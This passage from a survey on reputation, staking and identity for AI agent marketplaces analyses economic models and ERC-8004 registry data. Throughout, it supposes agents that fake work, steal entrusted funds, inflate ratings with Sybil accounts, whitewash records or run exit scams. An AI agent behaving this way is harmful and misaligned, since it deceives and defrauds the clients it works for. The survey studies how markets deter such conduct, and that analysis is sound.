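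Somebody can still collect several identifiers by borrowing other people's real identities, although Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be reluctant to lend theirs. If the arena is large enough that one identifier covers all online trade, a bad record follows the cheat everywhere, but other people can also link activities that an honest user would rather keep apart.

For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to the principal, who can always create another agent. *From Social Brains to Agent Societies*, a newsletter survey by sphelps, describes a platform, PipeIQ, that links agents to people by attaching proof of a verified human operator to an agent's identity. But this proof does not by itself stop one person from operating fifty agents with separate records, whereas Friedman and Resnick's rule would require all fifty to share one record.

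### Reputations that wear out

In the repeated forklift game, clients abandon an agent after a single failure. Real clients are more likely to weigh the failure against the rest of the agent's record. In their survey *Seller Reputation*, Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008) call this the learning approach, because customers use the record to learn what kind of seller they are dealing with.

A long record of good work makes clients slower to learn that an agent is cheating. Suppose clients believe that an agent is either reliable and fails 5 per cent of checks, or a habitual cheat and fails half. If they think the two equally likely, one failure cuts their confidence that the agent is reliable from 50 per cent to 9 per cent. If a long run of good work has already raised their confidence to 99.9 per cent, the same failure cuts it only to 99 per cent. A dishonest agent with an excellent record can therefore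 fake its work occasionally and lose little of its clients' confidence.

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2004) that such a reputation cannot last forever. In their model, a seller may be a type that always behaves well or a normal type that acts in its own interest. Customers see only noisy evidence of the seller's conduct. Once their beliefs have settled, the normal type loses almost nothing from each small lapse, but the lapses add up until customers almost certainly learn its type. The result applies to conduct that the seller wouldn't choose in a one-off sale, such as doing $6 of honest work after the client has paid.

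The result depends on this noise. If customers could see every action, a single lapse would expose the seller, and the fear of exposure could keep it honest indefinitely. Reputation can also be a strong incentive early in a seller's career, so the customers at risk are mainly those who arrive later. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing customers' doubts about the seller, such as the possibility that its type has changed. A market could create a similar effect by giving recent jobs more weight than old ones, though each job wrongly marked as a failure would then do an honest agent more damage.

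### Reputations for sale

A cheat can also buy a good record from somebody else. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is their name. If customers can't see when a firm changes hands, an active market in names develops. There is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names, because customers would then trust those names completely and bad firms would want to buy them too.

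Yet the chance to sell a name can also improve behaviour. An owner about to retire normally has little reason to protect a reputation, but will look after it if somebody will pay for it. In Tadelis's later paper, *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (2001), the market for names gives old owners as strong an incentive to work hard as young owners have. But able buyers can't outbid less able ones, so a good name doesn't reliably end up with a good owner. In Marvel and Ye's *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation* (2008), good sellers are more likely to be able to sell their names when they retire, but the trade in names reduces what their reputations earn them while they are still working.

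An agent's name is particularly easy to sell if it is a transferable token, as in ERC-8004. With a discount factor of 0.95, an honest buyer would pay at most $80 for an established name in the forklift market. A buyer that could sell nine fakes before anyone noticed would pay up to $90.

Telling clients that a name has been sold may not solve the problem. According to Tadelis, society can be worse off when clients observe these sales. One likely reason is that a retiring owner has no incentive to protect a name if clients will discount it after the sale.

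### What persists when the agent is software?

An agent can keep its name and ratings even if its principal replaces its language model, rewrites its instructions or wipes its memory overnight, whereas a human translator who keeps the same name is still the same person.

Suppose an agent has passed 980 of its first 1,000 jobs, and its principal then switches to a cheap model that fails half the time. After twenty more jobs, the agent's overall pass rate is still 97.1 per cent, down from 98. The principal still has a reputation to lose, so the threat of lost business may continue to restrain it, but the record is now a poor guide to the quality of the next job. A record meant to deter misconduct therefore has to follow whoever keeps the earnings, while one meant to predict quality has to follow the software that does the work.

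Proposals for agent identifiers differ in what they attach to the name. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose *identity binding*, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to car registration, where a number plate leads to a driver. The link doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the identity and release it only for legal action, or confirm only that a real person is responsible. In *certification*, which they treat separately, an issuer makes a revocable claim about the agent itself, such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy it has. An *agent ID* would hold both kinds of information.

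*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) attaches the identifier to a much smaller unit, an *instance* of a system. An instance is roughly one chat session, consisting of the text the model is working with and the user who started it. Two instances of the same system can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions or an attacker has hijacked one of them. An ID could therefore include the instance's instructions and external memory, the system's test results, any past incidents, and links to other instances that created it or that it created. If an agent sent out a hundred copies of itself to cheat a hundred clients, those links could help an investigator trace the copies to a common source.

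An instance that lasts for one job never builds up a reputation, so its record has to be combined with others. The 2024 proposal would allow an ID to list incidents for the instance, its user, one version of the system or several versions. These records can give very different impressions. For example, an agent with no incidents may run on a model that has failed repeatedly for other people, or a user with many past complaints may have just adopted an excellent model.

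| What the name identifies | What the record follows | What can change under the same name |
|---|---|---|
| A cryptographic key | Whoever controls the key | Owner, model, instructions and memory |
| A person or company | The principal | Model, instructions and memory |
| A version of a system | The software | Principal, instructions and memory |
| An instance | One session | The contents of the session, until it ends |

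A market could combine the second and third of these by keeping a permanent record for the principal and starting a separate quality score whenever the model changes. That would preserve the penalty for misconduct and warn clients that old ratings may no longer apply. It would also discourage honest upgrades, since a better model would start with no ratings of its own. Somebody would also have to decide which changes require a new score, because new instructions can alter an agent's work as much as a new model can.

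It also matters how widely an agent's identifier is recognised. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which are meaningful only within one domain, from global ones, which others can refer to from anywhere on the internet. An agent with only a local identifier could leave a bad record behind by moving to another marketplace. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests identifiers that link each action to the agent's user, developer and deployer (the organisation that runs it). A client could then see whether a fault more likely lay with the principal or with a supplier whose model many other agents use.

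Reputation can keep an agent honest only if the client receives a genuine ID that belongs to the agent it is dealing with. *IDs for AI Systems*, by Chan and colleagues, describes three ways to deceive the client: altering an ID in transit, forging one in another's name, and attaching a genuine ID to a different instance. Encryption and digital signatures can guard against the first two. The third requires a verifiable link between the ID and each piece of the agent's output. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents handle money or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use services. A service that handles payments might, for example, accept fewer requests from agents without IDs, a milder form of the dues that Friedman and Resnick describe for newcomers.

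## Does a stake strengthen the discipline of reputation or weaken it?

Adding a stake to a reputation usually deters cheating more than the reputation alone, because the agent has more to lose. But locking up money also makes honest work less profitable, and a reputation is worth protecting only for the profits it brings. Gatta and colleagues' model includes both effects and also shows why a good reputation can itself be a reason to cheat.

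### More to lose and more to steal

The agent in the model handles clients' money for a fee, as a trading or payment agent might. How much money clients entrust to it depends on its rating and on how much evidence supports the rating. The fee, the share it could steal and the re-entry cost below are the paper's baseline values, scaled so that an agent with a perfect reputation handles $1,000 per period.

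| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *F* | Reputation level: the average rating, from 0 to 1 | Varies |
| *M* | Maturity: the evidence behind the rating, from 0 to 1 | Varies |
| *v*(*F*, *M*) | Business the agent handles per period | $1,000 × √(*FM*) |
| *f* | Fee, as a share of that business | 6% |
| *θ* | Share of the business it could steal | 70% |
| *κ* | Stake, as a share of the business | 0 or 30% |
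| *a* | Cost per period of locking up one dollar | 2 cents |
| *K* | Re-entry cost | $50 |
| *β* | Value today of a dollar earned next period | 0.90 or 0.95 |

An agent with a rating of 0.9 handles about $850 per period if its maturity is 0.8, but only $190 if its maturity is 0.04. In each period it either works honestly or steals. An honest agent earns its fee, bears the cost of its stake and decides how much to spend on quality, which gradually improves its rating. A thief takes 70 per cent of the money it is handling, forfeits its stake, pays the re-entry cost and starts again with its rating and maturity both at 0.01, which brings in $10 of business per period.

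The *temptation function* is the value of stealing now minus the value of staying honest:

Δ = (*θ* − *κ* − *f*)*v* + *aκv* − *K* + *βV*(restart) − [*βV*(carry on) − cost of quality].

The first term is what the agent steals, minus the stake it forfeits and the fee it gives up. The second is the capital cost that only an honest agent pays. *K* makes stealing less attractive. *βV*(restart) is what the agent can still expect to earn as a newcomer. The bracket is the value of the agent's future if it stays honest, minus what it pays to do good work.

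A better reputation increases both *v*, the amount an agent could steal, and the value of carrying on, which it could lose by stealing. The temptation to steal rises with reputation if *v* grows faster than the value of carrying on, and falls if *v* grows more slowly.

### When the best agents are the most tempted

If reputations hardly change from one period to the next, the answer depends on the sign of

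(*θ* − *κ*)(1 − *β*) − *f* + *aκ*.

An extra dollar of business adds *θ* − *κ* to the proceeds of a theft. It also adds *f* − *aκ* to honest profit in every period, which is worth (*f* − *aκ*)/(1 − *β*) today. The expression is the first amount minus the second, with both multiplied by 1 − *β*, so temptation rises with reputation when it is positive.

| Discount factor | Stake | Value of the expression | As reputation improves, temptation |
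|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | None | +0.010 | Rises |
| 0.95 | None | −0.025 | Falls |
| 0.90 | 30% of business | −0.014 | Falls |

The sign shows only how temptation changes with reputation. Whether stealing is profitable also depends on the re-entry cost and the value of starting again. With a discount factor of 0.90 and no stake, an agent that handles $1,000 per period earns $60 per period honestly, a future worth $600. If it steals, it gets $700, pays $50 to re-enter and has a newcomer's future worth about $5, for a total of about $655, so it does better to steal. An agent that handles $400 per period has an honest future worth $240 and would get about $235 by stealing, so it stays honest. The break-even point is $446 per period, and the agents above it are the ones that clients trust most.

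With a 30 per cent stake, the capital cost reduces the value of the $1,000 agent's future honest work to $540, but stealing would gain it only $355. The stake makes the agent's reputation slightly less valuable but still easily deters the theft.

The formula describes only the extreme case in which reputations never change, so a thief who starts again is stuck with $10 of business for ever. Stealing would be more attractive in a market where newcomers can build a good name quickly. Honest agents in this case also spend nothing on quality, because good work can't improve their ratings, so "honest" means only that they don't steal. Gatta and colleagues prove that the effect has the same direction when reputations change slowly enough, but the proof doesn't establish how slow that is.

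### What the stake costs

Reputation can greatly reduce the stake a market needs. If the $1,000 agent cared only about the current period, a stake of about $602 would be needed to stop it from stealing. If it also cares about future business, $69 is enough, again assuming a discount factor of 0.90 and reputations that don't change. *AME* (2026), a model of markets for generative AI, similarly concludes that even a small stake is sufficient if getting caught costs enough future income.

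A larger stake can nevertheless make stealing relatively more attractive to some agents. This happens when the agent has enough business and capital is expensive relative to its patience (*a* > 1 − *β*). Suppose *β* is 0.97 and each dollar of stake costs 5 cents per period. Without a stake, the $1,000 agent's honest future is worth $2,000 and stealing would bring $669. A 10 per cent stake reduces these to $1,833 and $568. The advantage of honesty shrinks from $1,331 to $1,266 because the stake costs a thief about $100 but an honest agent $167.

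Honesty still pays much more than stealing, and this follows from the paper's assumptions rather than the particular numbers. Gatta and colleagues assume that the capital cost *a* is lower than the fee *f*. If *a* is greater than 1 − *β*, then *f* must be too, so without a stake an agent's future earnings from staying honest are worth more than all the money it handles in one period. Established agents therefore don't steal, and under the paper's assumptions a stake never changes that. Only agents with very little business might steal, and a larger stake lowers the level of business below which they do. A larger stake therefore never expands the set of reputations at which stealing pays, at least when reputations don't change.

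Capital costs this high are probably unusual. If an agent discounts the future only because it could invest its money elsewhere, *a* and 1 − *β* are roughly equal. Any chance that its principal will switch it off makes 1 − *β* larger. *a* exceeds 1 − *β* only if the stake ties up especially valuable money, such as funds the agent needs for its own trading.

The assumptions also rule out *over-staking*, in which the stake costs an honest agent more than the agent earns in fees. Suppose an agent forwards payments for a 0.3 per cent fee and has to lock up half the value of each payment for a month. If capital costs 1 per cent a month, the stake costs 0.5 per cent of the payment and the agent loses money on every honest transaction. Gatta and colleagues suggest that stealing could then become more attractive as the stake rises, but leave the case for future work. The agent in their model can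 only carry on or steal, whereas a real one could also withdraw its stake and close, so the first sign of over-staking might be that honest agents leave.

A stake can also reduce the quality of honest work. In the example, a 30 per cent stake cuts the profit on $1,000 of business from $60 to $54. A better rating is then worth less to the agent, so it spends the same or less on earning one. The stake doesn't offset this, because the agent loses it for theft, not for mediocre work. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft, and suggest paying interest on it. If the interest covered the whole cost of capital, a stake would not reduce the value of a reputation in this model.

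### Keeping the name or losing it

Gatta and colleagues also solved the model numerically for reputations that change. They measured the *deviation region*, the share of all combinations of *F* and *M* at which stealing pays. This region was generally smaller when the stake was larger, and when a thief had to restart under a new identity instead of keeping its old name with a damaged rating.

Their formula gives an idea of the sizes. With a discount factor of 0.90 and reputations that don't change, the deviation region is:

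| After a theft | No stake | 30% stake |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts again under a new identity | 48% | 0% |
| The agent keeps its identity | 96% | 90% |

These are shares of possible reputations, not of agents, and most agents in a real market might be newcomers. The bottom row is also an extreme case, because a rating that never changes doesn't fall after a theft. But even a rating that changes slowly offers little protection. If each new rating has a weight of 5 per cent, a theft that earns a rating of zero cuts *F* by 5 per cent and the agent's business by about 2.5 per cent. The theft doesn't reduce *M*, because the old evidence remains on the record.

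In the model, a new identity is the harsher outcome because the comparison is between a forced restart and a mild penalty under the old name. Cheats normally change their names to escape punishment, and a thief free to choose would take whichever option left it with more business. A market therefore needs both a large drop in the rating after a theft and a large disadvantage to starting again.

### When the evaluator makes mistakes

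In the model, the market slashes every thief and never an honest agent. Real slashing is less precise, even when a program can prove the fault. SSV Network's *slashing post mortem september 2025* (2025) describes how 39 Ethereum validators, the computers that vote on new entries, lost part of their stakes. Their owner, the company Ankr, had accidentally run the same keys on two systems during maintenance. Rated, a site that tracks validators, lists 108 slashings for the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken and 99 for the financial firm Bitcoin Suisse. Both are established companies with reputations to protect, so carelessness is more likely than fraud.

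Adding errors to the model changes the result considerably. Suppose the evaluator catches only half of all thefts and sometimes takes an honest agent's whole stake by mistake. Such mistakes reduce honest profit in every period, exactly as a higher capital cost would. With a discount factor of 0.90, the $1,000 agent faces these choices:

| Stake and evaluator | Value of staying honest | Value of stealing | Deviation region |
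|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | $600 | $655 | 48% |
| 30% stake, no mistakes | $540 | $355 | 0% |
| 30% stake, catches half the thefts, wrongly slashes in 1% of periods | $510 | $505 | 0% |
| 30% stake, catches half the thefts, wrongly slashes in 5% of periods | $390 | $504 | 71% |

In the last row, the stake makes theft more common than it would be with no stake. With these numbers, a larger stake deters established agents from theft only if capital costs and wrongful slashing together take less than 5 per cent of the stake per period. This limit equals the detection rate multiplied by 1 − *β*, so it falls as agents become more patient. Reputation disciplines patient agents most, and they also lose the most future income to a bad evaluator.

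### Clients who respond

In the model, clients send the agent more business as its reputation improves, regardless of how that affects its incentives. Clients who understood the example would send it no more than $446 of business per period, just as Klein and Leffler's customers refuse a price at which the seller would do better to cheat. A market could also impose this limit for them. An agent with an excellent rating would then have less to steal, but it would also earn less from the rating.

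Agents could also raise their fees. If all agents must post a 30 per cent stake at a cost of 2 cents per dollar staked, raising the fee from 6 to 6.6 per cent would restore their profits from honest work, and clients would pay for the stake. How much of the cost agents could pass on would depend on competition from markets that require no stake.

Clients protected by a stake might also rely less on ratings. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (2026) found that, in a market for trading cards, seller reputation and third-party grading were partial substitutes in their effect on price. If stakes had the same effect, a good rating would bring in less extra business, and an agent would have less reason to protect it.

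### Probation and automatic punishment

Qazi's model of infrastructure networks treats reputation as a ladder. A provider in good standing receives full pay. If it fails a check, the network slashes its stake and puts it on probation at lower pay until it passes a set number of checks. Honesty is at least as profitable as cheating if the slashed stake plus the discounted loss from demotion is at least as large as the deterrence ratio, which is the gain from cheating divided by the detection gap. This condition must hold on every step of the ladder.

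In Qazi's worked example, the deterrence ratio is $20 and the largest feasible stake is $10, if one cost unit stands for a dollar. With a discount factor of 0.95, the gap between full pay and probation pay has to be $10.53 to cover the remaining $10. Probation pay must be at least $13.50 to keep honest providers in the network, so full pay is about $24. Without a stake, the pay gap would have to be $21.05 and full pay about $33. After allowing for honest providers that end up on probation by mistake, the $10 stake saves the network $8.50 per provider in each period.

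Long probation is a bad idea. Suppose that provider had to pass five checks at the same low pay before returning to full pay. Failing the first check would only send it back to the start, so it would have little to lose. The total penalty for failing that check would be $16.63, less than the $20 needed. The newcomer in the forklift market that faked its first report had the same incentive. Qazi finds that a single step of probation, followed by full pay, deters at least as well at no greater cost.

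In Qazi's model, unlike that of Gatta and colleagues, the cost of a stake doesn't weaken reputation. Every provider posts the same amount, whether in good standing or on probation, so the capital cost doesn't change what a provider loses when demoted. When the stake is a share of the business, agents with good reputations bear more of the cost. A fixed stake avoids this, but it doesn't grow with the amount an agent could steal. Qazi also leaves out gains from cheating that grow with a provider's reputation. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, those gains tempt the best agents most.

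Qazi argues that automatic slashing and demotion eliminate "the credibility problem entirely" because the network is certain to carry out its threats. But the model assumes that auditors are truthful, so the threat is only as credible as their reports. It also assumes that the network sets each provider's pay. In an open market, clients carry out the reputational punishment, and no program can stop them from hiring a known cheat at a discount.

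A provider must also be unable to escape probation by returning under a new name. Qazi counts registration fees, locked capital and the stake itself towards the cost of doing so. Counting the stake seems to overstate that cost, because a provider that has lost its whole stake must post a new one whether or not it changes its name. The model also limits each piece of hardware to one identity, which special keys on the device can enforce, but a software agent has no such device. Starting every newcomer on probation would remove the advantage of a new name, but newcomers would then bear the dues that Friedman and Resnick describe.

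### Stakes that shrink

Both models restore the stake to its full size after a slashing. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) studies networks that sell answers from language models and take only part of a stake for each fault. If the network takes a fifth of what remains each time and the provider doesn't top it up, a $100 stake loses $20 for the first fault, $16 for the second and $12.80 for the third. The provider saves the same amount on every fake answer, so a stake just large enough to deter the first fake is too small to deter a long series.

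Shang and colleagues calculated from the published rules of three such networks that a provider that persistently cheats could earn more than an honest one: 5.4 to 8.2 per cent more on EigenAI, 2.6 to 3.9 per cent on VeriLLM and 1.5 to 2.5 per cent on Sertn AVS. These figures describe incentives and do not show that any provider cheated. Expelling providers whose stake falls below a minimum hardly helps, because a stake would fall that far only after 9 to 44 detected faults. Requiring a full stake before the next job, as Qazi does, would close this particular gap.

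In simulations by Shang and colleagues, taking a provider's whole stake for its first fault made every cheating strategy unprofitable. But networks usually check answers by running the model again. Small differences between machines can make an honest answer look wrong, and an honest provider would then lose its whole stake.

Shang and colleagues propose linking the penalty for a fault to the provider's reputation. With their suggested settings, a provider loses about 20 per cent of its stake if it has a long clean record, 21.5 per cent if it is new and 50 per cent if it has an earlier fault. The design also checks suspicious providers more often and keeps stakes at risk for a time after a provider asks to withdraw them. In a simulation with the 20 per cent base penalty, the best steady cheating strategy still earned about 2.9 per cent more than honesty. Raising the base penalty to 30 per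 cent removed the gain.

Such a link also makes mistakes more costly. The basic version of the rule treats one detected fault as conclusive proof that a provider is a cheat, however many checks it later passes. An honest provider that failed one check by mistake would face the 50 per cent penalty from then on. *TRUST* (2026) proposes a scheme for human auditors in which a low reputation raises the chance of slashing rather than its size, and later good votes can repair the reputation. But the scheme counts any vote against the majority as a fault, so an auditor who is right when most others are wrong loses reputation and may lose money.

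## How is reputation gamed, and how much of it is gamed on live agent registries?

The reputation models described so far assume that an agent's record reflects what it did. But on an open registry, almost anyone can add to that record, and the agent's own principal often has the most to gain from doing so.

### How to get a record that misleads clients

Suppose the forklift agent has five ratings that average 60 out of 100. Its principal opens twenty new accounts, and each one rates the agent 100. The average rises to 92. This Sybil attack works because the rating system counts accounts rather than people, and accounts cost almost nothing. Requiring reviewers to buy something first makes the attack only slightly more expensive, because the principal is paying itself. If the market takes a 5 per cent fee, twenty fake purchases of a $10 report cost $10 in fees.

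In whitewashing, an agent gets rid of a bad record by returning under a cheap new name. Friedman and Resnick's work on cheap pseudonyms showed that whether this benefits the agent depends on the cost of re-entry.

*Malicious low ratings* exploit the same openness to hurt a rival. A rival with four ratings of 95 drops to an average of 76 after a single zero. The same zero would barely change the average of a rival with a thousand ratings, so the attack mainly hurts newcomers. It is probably less tempting than self-praise in a crowded market, because the attacker bears the whole burden but shares the benefit with every other competitor.

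An agent can also pad its record without lying. It might answer two hundred ten-cent questions perfectly, then advertise a 100 per cent success rate to clients who want a $10 report. The record is true, but it covers only $20 of easy work. This exploits scores that don't account for each job's difficulty or value. Weighting jobs by price helps, unless the agent's own principal hires it for expensive easy jobs.

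A milder example comes from open-source software, where maintainers often judge strangers by their earlier contributions. In February 2026 the security company Socket described an AI agent, operating as Kai Gritun, that had proposed about a hundred code changes within weeks of opening its account. Several well-known projects accepted some of them after human review, so the record was not fake. But people trusted a contribution history partly because it took a person months of work, and an agent can now produce one in two weeks.

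A *bought identity* has a genuine record that somebody else earned. The tactic works on any system that ties ratings to a transferable name.

In an exit scam, an agent earns a good reputation under its own name and then exploits it. For example, it might complete a hundred $10 jobs honestly, then accept $5,000 in advance for a large one and disappear. A filter for fake reviews would not have warned the client, because every earlier review was accurate. The client needed to limit the size of the job or hold back some of the money.

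### Scoring rules that resist fake reviewers

One defence against Sybil ratings is to give more weight to reviewers who are themselves trusted. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed the best-known version, EigenTrust, in 2003 for file-sharing networks, where some users passed off corrupt files as songs.

Each participant divides one unit of trust among the others in proportion to its good experiences with them. The system starts by trusting a few participants chosen in advance. In every round, it passes each participant's trust on to those it rated well and returns a fixed share, *a*, to the chosen few. Participant *j*'s trust after each round is

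*t*ⱼ = (1 − *a*) × Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ*t*ᵢ + *a* × *p*ⱼ,

where *t*ᵢ is the trust that participant *i* held before the round, *c*ᵢⱼ is the share of it that *i* gives to *j*, and *p*ⱼ is *j*'s share of the trust reserved for the chosen few. The totals settle after enough rounds. A thousand fake accounts that praise one another end up with nothing if nobody else rates them well, because no trust ever reaches them.

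Fake accounts help a dishonest agent once it receives a little real trust. Suppose *a* is 0.2 and there is one pre-trusted reviewer, which gives 90 per cent of its trust to an honest agent and 10 per cent to a dishonest one. The honest agent gives all its trust back to the reviewer. If the dishonest agent did the same, it would hold 4.4 per cent of all trust. If it instead creates one fake account and the two give all their trust to each other, its share rises to 10.5 per cent and the fake holds another 8.4 per cent. Adding more fakes would not increase the ring's total, because the ring can hold at most 1/*a*, or five, times the trust that flows in from outside each round. A larger *a* would lower that limit, but it would also give more power to whoever chose the pre-trusted reviewers.

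Cheng and Friedman proved in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005) that no *symmetric* rule can avoid this problem. A symmetric rule scores agents using only the pattern of ratings and treats no participant as special. An attacker can defeat it by copying the whole market. If a hundred agents have rated one another, the attacker creates a hundred fakes that rate one another in exactly the same way. One of the fakes then has the same position as the best real agent, so the rule has to give it the same score. A plain average of everyone's ratings is symmetric, and so is any formula that produces one public score without deciding in advance whom to trust.

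A rule can do better if it calculates trust from one client's point of view. Suppose a client places 10 units of trust in a reviewer, and the reviewer places 3 units in an agent. Under the *maximum flow* rule, each rating caps how much trust can pass through it, so at most 3 units can reach the agent. Any Sybils the agent creates can receive the client's trust only through the agent, so they can't raise that cap. Cheng and Friedman showed that an agent can't raise its own score with Sybils under this rule, though it may still be able to improve its rank by lowering others' scores. A rule that uses only the strongest single chain of ratings protects ranks too. *AgentValve* (2026) applies a similar limit to payments between agents.

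Under these rules, each client sees different scores, so an agent has no single score to advertise. An agent with no chain of ratings leading back to the client scores zero, however good it is. Flow rules also can't help a client whose trusted reviewers are careless, and they do nothing about exit scams.

### What ERC-8004 records

ERC-8004 is the largest open test of agent reputation so far. It has three registries, each a smart contract deployed once on every participating blockchain.

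The *identity registry* gives each agent a number and a transferable token of the kind used to trade digital art. The token points to a registration file, stored elsewhere, that lists the agent's name, description and contact addresses. Whoever owns the token owns the agent. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a transfer clears the agent's payout address. But the ratings stay with the agent's number, so they pass to the buyer.

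Another draft Ethereum standard takes the same approach to trust between named parties. The new owner of a name inherits the trust that others placed in it, although short expiry dates limit part of the risk. By contrast, *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed registry that would link an agent's identities on several blockchains, uses a token that nobody can transfer, which would stop open sales. A principal could still sell the secret key that controls the agent, though the buyer would have to trust the seller not to keep a copy.

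Transfers of agents are common, but they aren't good evidence that people are trading reputations. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found 1,961 transfers involving 1,816 of the first 10,000 agents in roughly the first two weeks. Many of these may be deliveries from whoever registered an agent to its intended owner. On Base, a blockchain built by the exchange Coinbase, Xiong and colleagues found that an account linked to the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses.

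The *reputation registry* stores a number for each rating, along with optional labels and a link to a longer review. The contract bars an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it, but accepts ratings from any other address. Reviewers can revoke a rating, which marks it as withdrawn without deleting it, and anyone can attach a reply.

An earlier version of the standard limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required an agent to sign an authorisation before a client could rate it. According to Ethereum's text, this "only partially mitigates spam", because a principal could still authorise its own fake clients. The deployed contracts have neither restriction. Dropping the authorisation made malicious low ratings easier, but it also stopped agents from choosing who could review them.

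The *validation registry* is meant to protect more valuable jobs by recording independent checks of an agent's work, such as re-runs of a job. Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of it on the main networks by May 2026, so clients using the registries had only identities and ratings to rely on.

### The agents on the register

Xiong and colleagues collected all 173,473 registrations and 155,300 ratings on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch until 13 May 2026.

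| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
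| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only about 12,000 of the registered agents had both a valid registration file and at least one declared service. Fewer may have been working, because the study counted declared services without confirming that each one worked. On Ethereum, 53 per cent of agents had no link to a file. On BNB Smart Chain, most had a valid file, but many of the descriptions were copies. Across the registries, 49,187 agents, almost all on that chain, used the same template, which described an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation".

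Some of this is harmless. A platform may reserve thousands of identities for future customers, as Nookplot's deliveries suggest. But bulk registration makes the number of registered agents a poor measure of how many are for hire. Liu found that the first 10,000 Ethereum agents all joined within eight hours on 29 January 2026 and belonged to 394 wallets. Only 72 of the agents had a file that Liu could retrieve and read.

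Later data for Ethereum show little change. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David used data to 9 June 2026 and counted about 34,000 agents, 95 per cent of which had no recorded clients. Agents rarely rated other agents. Commenters pointed out that much of the trade may happen off the blockchain and leave no record there. OB-David agreed that measurement was significantly limited on Ethereum, where fees are high, and noted that Base was much busier.

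### What the ratings contain

On 30 January 2026, the day after the Ethereum registry opened, somebody gave agent 14645 a score of 80. The record, in Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), lists the comment "The way they've standardized agent interactions is going to change the industry" as the reason for the score and doesn't mention any job.

Xiong and colleagues searched the file attached to each rating for any claim of a payment or a completed task, and at least 98.7 per cent of ratings on every chain had neither. A genuine customer might not attach proof, so they also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of dollar-token transfer that x402 payments use. Only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had, and those reviewers wrote 5.1 per cent of the ratings. The check counted a payment to anyone, for any purpose, so it may overcount customers. It would also miss customers who paid in another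 way or from a different wallet, so it doesn't prove that the other ratings were invented.

Many of the rated agents are unlikely to have had customers. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a registration file, so a client couldn't have used the registry to find out what the agents offered or how to reach them.

The scores also measure different things, because the standard lets reviewers report a quality rating, a response time in milliseconds or an agent's revenue in dollars in the same field. Xiong and colleagues found 764 values above 100 on Base, and 730 of them were revenue figures. Filtering by label doesn't fully solve this. Under the label "review" on Ethereum, some reviewers used a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100, so a 5 could be the best possible score or a very low one.

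### The price of a good score

The registry's built-in summary is a plain average. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and its principal wants to reach a threshold *τ* by adding *k* ratings at the maximum, *v*. The new average is (*nm* + *kv*)/(*n* + *k*). Setting this equal to *τ* and rounding up gives

*k* = ⌈*n*(*τ* − *m*)/(*v* − *τ*)⌉.

If the threshold is an average rating of 90 out of 100, an agent with two ratings averaging 85 needs one more rating of 100 to reach it. An agent with a thousand ratings averaging 80 needs a thousand more ratings of 100, which would cost $2.70 on Base or $55 on Ethereum at the median fee.

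Xiong and colleagues applied this formula to ratings that appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100. On all three chains, the median agent needed one more top rating to reach 90, and between 68 and 88 per cent of agents needed five or fewer. This is mainly because rated agents have few ratings, on average 2.0 on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain. The median price of a trusted-looking score was therefore the fee for a single rating, which ranged from $0.0027 on Base to $0.055 on Ethereum.

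The formula assumes that the market caps each score at 100, but the contract accepts values as large as 10³⁸, positive or negative. Without a cap, one rating can move the average to almost any value. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

Using the median instead of the average would prevent that, because an attacker would need about as many fake ratings as there were real ones. But matching 1,552 ratings at the Base fee would cost only about $4.20, a fraction of a cent each, so a better formula helps much less than it would if ratings were expensive.

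To judge whether the attack was worth making, Xiong and colleagues estimated how much money rated agents handle. Among agents on Base with at least one payment they could trace, the median had received $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. The median is 259 times the cost of the attack. Manipulation is therefore cheap relative to agents' income, but it may not be profitable, because past income doesn't measure what a fake rating would earn. The sums also leave out escrow payments and payments into wallets shared by several agents. The visible sums are so small that people may have been inflating scores in the hope of future business or rewards. The researchers did not try to establish whether anyone lost money as a result of the inflated scores.

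### Who wrote the reviews?

A new blockchain account can't pay fees until somebody sends it some of the network's currency, so Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybils by recording who first funded each reviewer. They grouped reviewers whose funding led back to the same account, directly or through other accounts, including across chains. The test flagged 73.5 per cent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 per cent on Base.

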